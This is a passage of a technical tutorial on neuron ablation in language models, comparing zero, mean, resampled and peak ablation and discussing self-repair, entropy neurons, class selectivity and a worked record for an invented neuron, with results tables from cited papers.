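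The projection covers only the direct path from the neuron to the prediction, and later layers may also use the neuron's output. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models. In each, they selected neurons and other directions whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and measured how each one affected the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. One or two neurons per model accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect. Some of the others had no measurable effect, and some pushed against the correct verdict. A label based on output weights therefore needs an intervention to confirm it.

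### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablating a neuron takes three steps.

1. Run the model on a text and record the output of interest, such as the loss or the probability of a particular token.
2. Run it again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with a replacement value and let the later layers recompute.
3. Compare the two outputs and average the difference over many texts.

The methods differ in the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a reference corpus. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes this average from 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resampled ablation runs the model on a second text, the donor, and copies the neuron's activation from the same position. The table shows all three for the invented "Lisbon" neuron, with "She sat in silence on Friday"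 as the donor.

| Activation | Rain | fell | in | Lisbon | on | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 2.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Resampled | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Zero ablation removes both the constant and the varying part of what the neuron adds to the residual stream, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resampling keeps the values realistic but breaks the link between each value and its token. If the replacement values come from the same corpus, the neuron's mean, variance, firing fraction and kurtosis stay the same on average. This applies to a real network the same reassignment that showed why these statistics don't determine a neuron's role. If the predictions change, the model depends on which token has which value.

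The donor determines what the test can detect. If the donor were "Snow fell in Porto on Monday", the neuron might have a value of 2.8 on "Porto", and the ablation would change almost nothing. A donor about another Portuguese city tests whether the model uses the neuron to distinguish Lisbon from that city, while a donor that mentions no city tests whether the model uses it to recognise cities.

Resampling also makes larger changes than mean ablation. For the Lisbon neuron, the average squared change in activation is 1.47 with mean ablation, 1.51 with zero ablation, and 2.93 with resampling, when donors are drawn at random from the neuron's distribution. The last figure is twice the variance because the original and the donor both vary.

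Papers use the term "resample ablation" in two ways. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the donor is an unrelated text. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it is an altered version of the same prompt, so the ablation changes much less. A report should therefore name the method and describe the donor.

### Unnatural values

Ablation can harm a model by removing information and by giving later layers values they rarely receive, according to *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024). Replacing an activation with any constant removes the same information, so differences in harm between constants reflect how unusual those values are for later layers. The paper's method, peak ablation, uses the component's most common value, which is about −0.3 for the Lisbon neuron.

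They replaced a random half of the coordinates of the heads' result vectors in four models, then measured how accurately the models predicted a token or, for ViT, classified an image.

| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
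| Values from random tokens or pixels | 27.5% | 26.1% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

The three constants give similar results, and some of the differences between them are no larger than the variation across random choices of coordinates. Resampling does much more damage, but the donors here were random tokens or pixels, and donors from ordinary text might do less damage.

Zero and mean ablation give similar results when the mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured how much each method reduced accuracy on several grammar tests. The correlation between the two sets of reductions was at least 0.988 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are tiny. It was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differ from zero.

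Ahmad and colleagues show how zero can do something quite different from removing a signal. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that otherwise match. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, they define the dose of a replacement value v as

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

The original value has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the paired false one. Replacing 3 with the midpoint, 2, removes the signal that distinguishes the two statements. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which goes past the value for the false statement. Zero ablation would reverse and exaggerate the signal, so the damage would overstate how much the model loses without the neuron.

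### Redundancy and self-repair

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose two neurons each add 10 to a later head's attention score for "Lisbon", and 100 other tokens have a score of 0. The head's attention weight on "Lisbon" is e²⁰/(e²⁰ + 100), which is almost exactly 1. Ablating either neuron alone lowers the weight only to 0.995, so both would look useless if tested one at a time, but ablating both together lowers it to 0.01.

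*Many Are My Names* (2026) describes this problem for learned features. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior associated with it. Several features can share a representation, and the model can recover the same information from other tokens.

Later components sometimes offset an ablation too, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that when this happens, ranking components by the total effect of ablating them misrepresents the intact network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) resampled individual heads and found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and noisy.

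Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair doesn't require a backup to switch on after an ablation. In the intact model, some later neurons already counteract the verdict in proportion to the signal they receive. When an ablation weakens that signal, they counteract the verdict less, which looks like repair. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a contribution to the verdict that changed reliably and roughly linearly as the signal was varied, and for 52 of those the change would offset the ablation. This is good evidence for the mechanism in their main task, but they chose the directions for their truth-related output words, and the relationship was linear only between the original signal and its full reversal. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes beyond this evidence.

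*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in brains. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that could work without the region. Hu and colleagues conclude that an ablation effect can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Finding out what it does requires stating a specific operation and predicting which quantities should change, where they should change, and which should stay the same.

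An ablation result also needs a control and a confidence interval. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B, performance on a set of school maths problems fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%, so the damage depended on which heads were removed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablates a direction that failed an earlier validation check, to see whether the procedure disturbs the model in general. It computes intervals by resampling whole questions, because each question appears in five related conversations.

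### Class selectivity and ablation damage

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether a statistic of a unit's activations predicts how much a network needs that unit. They studied image classifiers, where a unit was either a neuron or a feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces across an image. For each unit, they computed

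class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other)/(μ_max + μ_other),

where μ_max is the average activation on the unit's strongest class and μ_other is the average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured the change in test loss. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the change in loss was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less harm. Almost all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective feature maps did no more harm than removing others.

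The experiment is good evidence that selectivity is a poor measure of importance, but weaker evidence that selective units are useless. A unit that helps with only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can improve the results on only about 0.1% of the test images, which an average over all classes would hide. A unit's contribution could also be hidden if other units do the same job. Hu and colleagues note that later work found interpretable units in image models and changed the models' behavior by manipulating them.

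In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) report a similar gap in the language model LLaMA2-7B. They compared neurons chosen by how often they activate on Vietnamese text with neurons chosen by their estimated contribution to the output. The table shows accuracy after setting each group to zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Vietnamese reading test | English knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 45.8% |
| Chosen by activation | 38.3% | 45.5% |
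| Same number, chosen at random | 36.0% | 44.9% |
| Chosen by estimated contribution | 22.3% | 35.2% |

Removing the neurons chosen by activation did less damage than removing random ones. The neurons chosen by contribution clearly mattered, but not only for Vietnamese, since removing them also lowered English accuracy by more than 10 points. The Vietnamese test has four options per question, so 22.3% accuracy is no better than guessing. Le and Li also use kurtosis, but they compute it from the estimated contributions and treat a high value only as a reason to test a neuron.

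### Why zero can do less harm than the mean, or much more

Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation because setting many feature maps to their means did more damage to the CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero. The opposite happened with the massive activations in LLaMA2, where setting them to zero ruined the model and fixing them at their mean did no harm. Both results make sense given the values each component usually takes.

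The image networks used ReLU, so a feature map typically outputs zero when its pattern is absent from the image. In that case, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation adds a weak false signal. These false signals could add up when many feature maps are ablated at once. This seems the most likely explanation, although Morcos and colleagues didn't test it.

Zero is far outside the usual range of a massive activation. The largest one in LLaMA2-13B varies so little that zero is about 88 standard deviations from its mean, and fixing it at that mean barely changes it.

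| Component | Usual value | Effect of zero | Effect of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse ReLU unit | 0 | None when the unit is off | Adds a weak signal when the unit is off |
| Massive activation | Close to its mean, far from 0 | Gives later layers a value they never normally receive | Almost none |
| Coordinate centred on 0 | Close to 0 | Removes the variation | Almost the same as zero |

The mean has to be taken over the right tokens. The LLaMA2-13B value would be only about −0.6 if averaged over all tokens in 2,048-token contexts, so using this mean would be nearly the same as zero ablation and presumably as harmful.

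### Entropy neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons that seem to do nothing when judged only by their direct effect on the logits. These neurons have long output vectors but hardly favor any token over another. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier noticed them in GPT-2 and suggested that they regulate entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

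The explanation involves the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the part of the stream that the unembedding can read has length 3, and a neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding cannot read. The total length is now 5, so every difference between logits shrinks to 3/5 of its original size. If the top token's logit was 5 above that of its only rival, it is now 3 above, so the model still predicts the same token, but with a probability of 95.3% instead of 99.3%.

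In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. Stolfo and colleagues found six neurons in the last layer that write almost entirely into those directions. To test whether these neurons act by changing the normalisation's divisor, they fixed each neuron's activation at its mean over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss once with the divisor recalculated (the total effect) and once with it kept at its original value (the direct effect).

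For 100 random neurons, the direct and total effects were about the same. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some it was only a small fraction of it. The team averaged the absolute change in loss on each token. Signed changes could cancel, because a neuron that lowers confidence will raise the loss on some tokens and reduce it on others.

They then looked at neuron 11.2378 on sequences in which the same 100 tokens appeared twice. The model becomes much more confident during the second copy because it can predict each token from the first. When they capped the neuron's activation during the second copy at its mean from the first, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence on repeated text. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the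 model is confidently wrong.

The team also tested what drives this neuron by intervening on induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current text and predict the token that followed it. When the team forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation during the second copy of the repeated text fell almost to its level during the first. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other models, up to LLaMA2-7B, but the neurons' effects varied.

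The same study shows that output weights can also suggest the wrong role. Interventions showed that neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Its output weights suggest the opposite, because they suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. On average, the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them corrects the excess.

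### A speech-verb neuron

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies small models whose training forces most weights to be exactly zero. In one model, trained on simple stories, about 98% of the weights are zero, so it is feasible to test a neuron's remaining input weights one by one.

One of their examples is neuron 2461 in layer 1. Before the nonlinearity, its activation has a mean of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Its highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly on "is" and "are". Most people who saw only the activations would call it a speech-verb detector.

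The neuron has 86 non-zero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim analysed the 20 with the strongest effects. They set each weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule for those tokens as a short program. To test the rule, they removed the weight everywhere except on tokens that fit the rule. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.980 to 2.990, and restoring it on those tokens brings the loss back to 2.981, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight on all the other tokens recovers at most 25%, and no more than half of all tokens fit the rule.

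| Apparent role of the weight | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Raises the activation on speech verbs such as "said" and "roared" | 6 |
| Lowers it on mental verbs such as "thought" and "believed" | 3 |
| Lowers it on "would" and "could" | 1 |
| Responds to commas and full stops between clauses | 7 |
| Responds to particular words or phrases, such as "as" | 3 |

The weights show that the neuron separates speech verbs from similar verbs, a distinction missing from the label based on its activations. They also help explain the low values on "is" and "are". In these stories, both words often come one or two tokens after punctuation, so the neuron may be responding partly to the punctuation. The lowest values probably have little direct effect, because GELU turns both −2 and −7 into numbers within 0.05 of zero. The negative weights presumably matter more where they stop the neuron from firing.

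Some roles are less certain than others. The rule for "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of the effect and failed the test. The rule for "as" recovered 122%, and elsewhere in the paper Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat values above 100% as numerically unreliable. They also acknowledge that their method shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. The analysis covers the neuron's input weights, not what the neuron writes to the stream.

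The method works much worse on ordinary models. On new text, 9.6% of the sampled non-zero weights in the sparse story model reliably passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

### What each statistic supports

For each statistic, the table lists a claim it can support, a stronger claim it can't, and a test that would help to justify the stronger claim.

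| Statistic | Supported | Not supported | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The neuron's average activation on this corpus is 0.48. | The model needs the constant that the neuron adds. | Compare zero ablation with mean ablation. If only zero does harm, the constant matters. |
| Variance | This neuron varies more than others in its layer. | The model relies on this variation. | Fix the neuron at its mean, and do the same to random neurons. |
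| Firing fraction | The neuron exceeds zero on 2% of tokens. | The neuron detects something rare that the model uses. | Test a description on new text, then resample the neuron on tokens where it fires. |
| No firings | The neuron never fired on 20 million tokens. | The neuron is useless. | Run the model on other kinds of text and on inputs designed to activate the neuron. |
| Kurtosis | A few tokens produce extreme values. | The neuron responds to a single concept. | Read examples from the whole range and look for counterexamples. |
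| Two peaks | The values form two groups. | The model uses the neuron as a switch. | Move the value from one peak to the other without changing the text. |
| Effective rank | The layer's effective rank is about 2,500. | The model needs 2,500 directions. | Keep only some of the directions and measure the loss. |
| Narrow bootstrap interval | Other documents from this corpus would give a similar value. | The value would be similar on other text or after retraining. | Repeat the measurement on another corpus and another training run. |

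Each test addresses only the gap in its own row. For example, if moving a value from one peak to the other changes the prediction, the model responds to the switch, but we still don't know what the switch represents.

### A record for the two-state neuron

The record below describes the two-state neuron from the discussion of distribution shapes. The neuron, model and corpus are all invented. The intervals are those we would get by resampling documents if the on state had a correlation of 0.05 within documents and the values within each state were independent.

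- Model: a 12-block language model with ReLU neurons, release 1.0, run in 32-bit precision with running totals in 64-bit.
- Recording point: neuron 7 in the feed-forward layer of block 11, before ReLU.
- Corpus: English web pages, version 1.0, test split. The sample is 10,000 random documents (seed 0) of at least 1,001 tokens, using the first 1,001 tokens of each, with no opening marker or padding.
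- Exclusions: the first token of each document, summarised separately. This leaves 10 million tokens.

| Statistic | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.900 | −1.903 to −1.897 |
| Variance | 0.755 | 0.740 to 0.770 |
| Firing fraction above 0 | 2.00% | 1.94% to 2.06% |
| Skewness | 3.92 | 3.91 to 3.93 |
| Kurtosis | 25.7 | 25.4 to 26.0 |
| 99.9th percentile | 4.64 | 4.63 to 4.66 |
| Number of peaks | 2 | 2 in all 1,000 resamples |
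| Share of first tokens above 0 | 0 of 10,000 | 0% to 0.03% |

Suppose we also read the examples and find that the neuron fires on numbers. At least three circuits could produce this record and these examples.

- Unit words: the neuron raises the probability of words such as "kilometres" and "percent" after a number.
- Confidence: the neuron writes in directions that the last block and the unembedding ignore, which makes the model less confident about what follows a number.
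- Redundant pair: the neuron and a second one both signal a number to a head in the last block, and either signal is enough to make the head attend to it.

The neuron's input weights and the earlier layers could be identical in all three circuits, so collecting more activations wouldn't help tell the circuits apart, but examining the output weights and running ablations would.

| Test | Unit words | Confidence | Redundant pair |
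|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the output vector by the unembedding | Large values for unit words | Close to zero for all tokens | No clear pattern |
| Fix the neuron at its mean | Unit words become less likely | The model becomes more confident but usually predicts the same token | Almost no change |
| Do the same with the later normalisation divisors held fixed | Unit words become less likely | Almost no change | Almost no change |
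| Fix the neuron and its closest counterpart | Similar to fixing the neuron alone | Similar to fixing the neuron alone | The head stops attending to numbers |

The last test also distinguishes the redundant pair from a neuron that the model doesn't use, which would give almost no change in the second and third tests as well.

Zero and mean ablation are nearly equivalent for this neuron. ReLU turns the pre-activation mean of −1.90 into zero, and the mean after ReLU is only 0.06. The choice of which tokens to average over matters more. If the ablation raises the loss by 0.1 on the 2% of tokens where the neuron fires and nowhere else, the average over all tokens rises by only 0.002. We should therefore report the effect on those tokens separately, with an interval from resampling documents.

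If the results matched the first circuit, we could write: "On these English web pages, the neuron fires on 2.0% of tokens, mostly numbers, and fixing it at its mean makes unit words less likely on those tokens." We couldn't write that the model predicts unit words through this neuron, because other components might contribute just as much.
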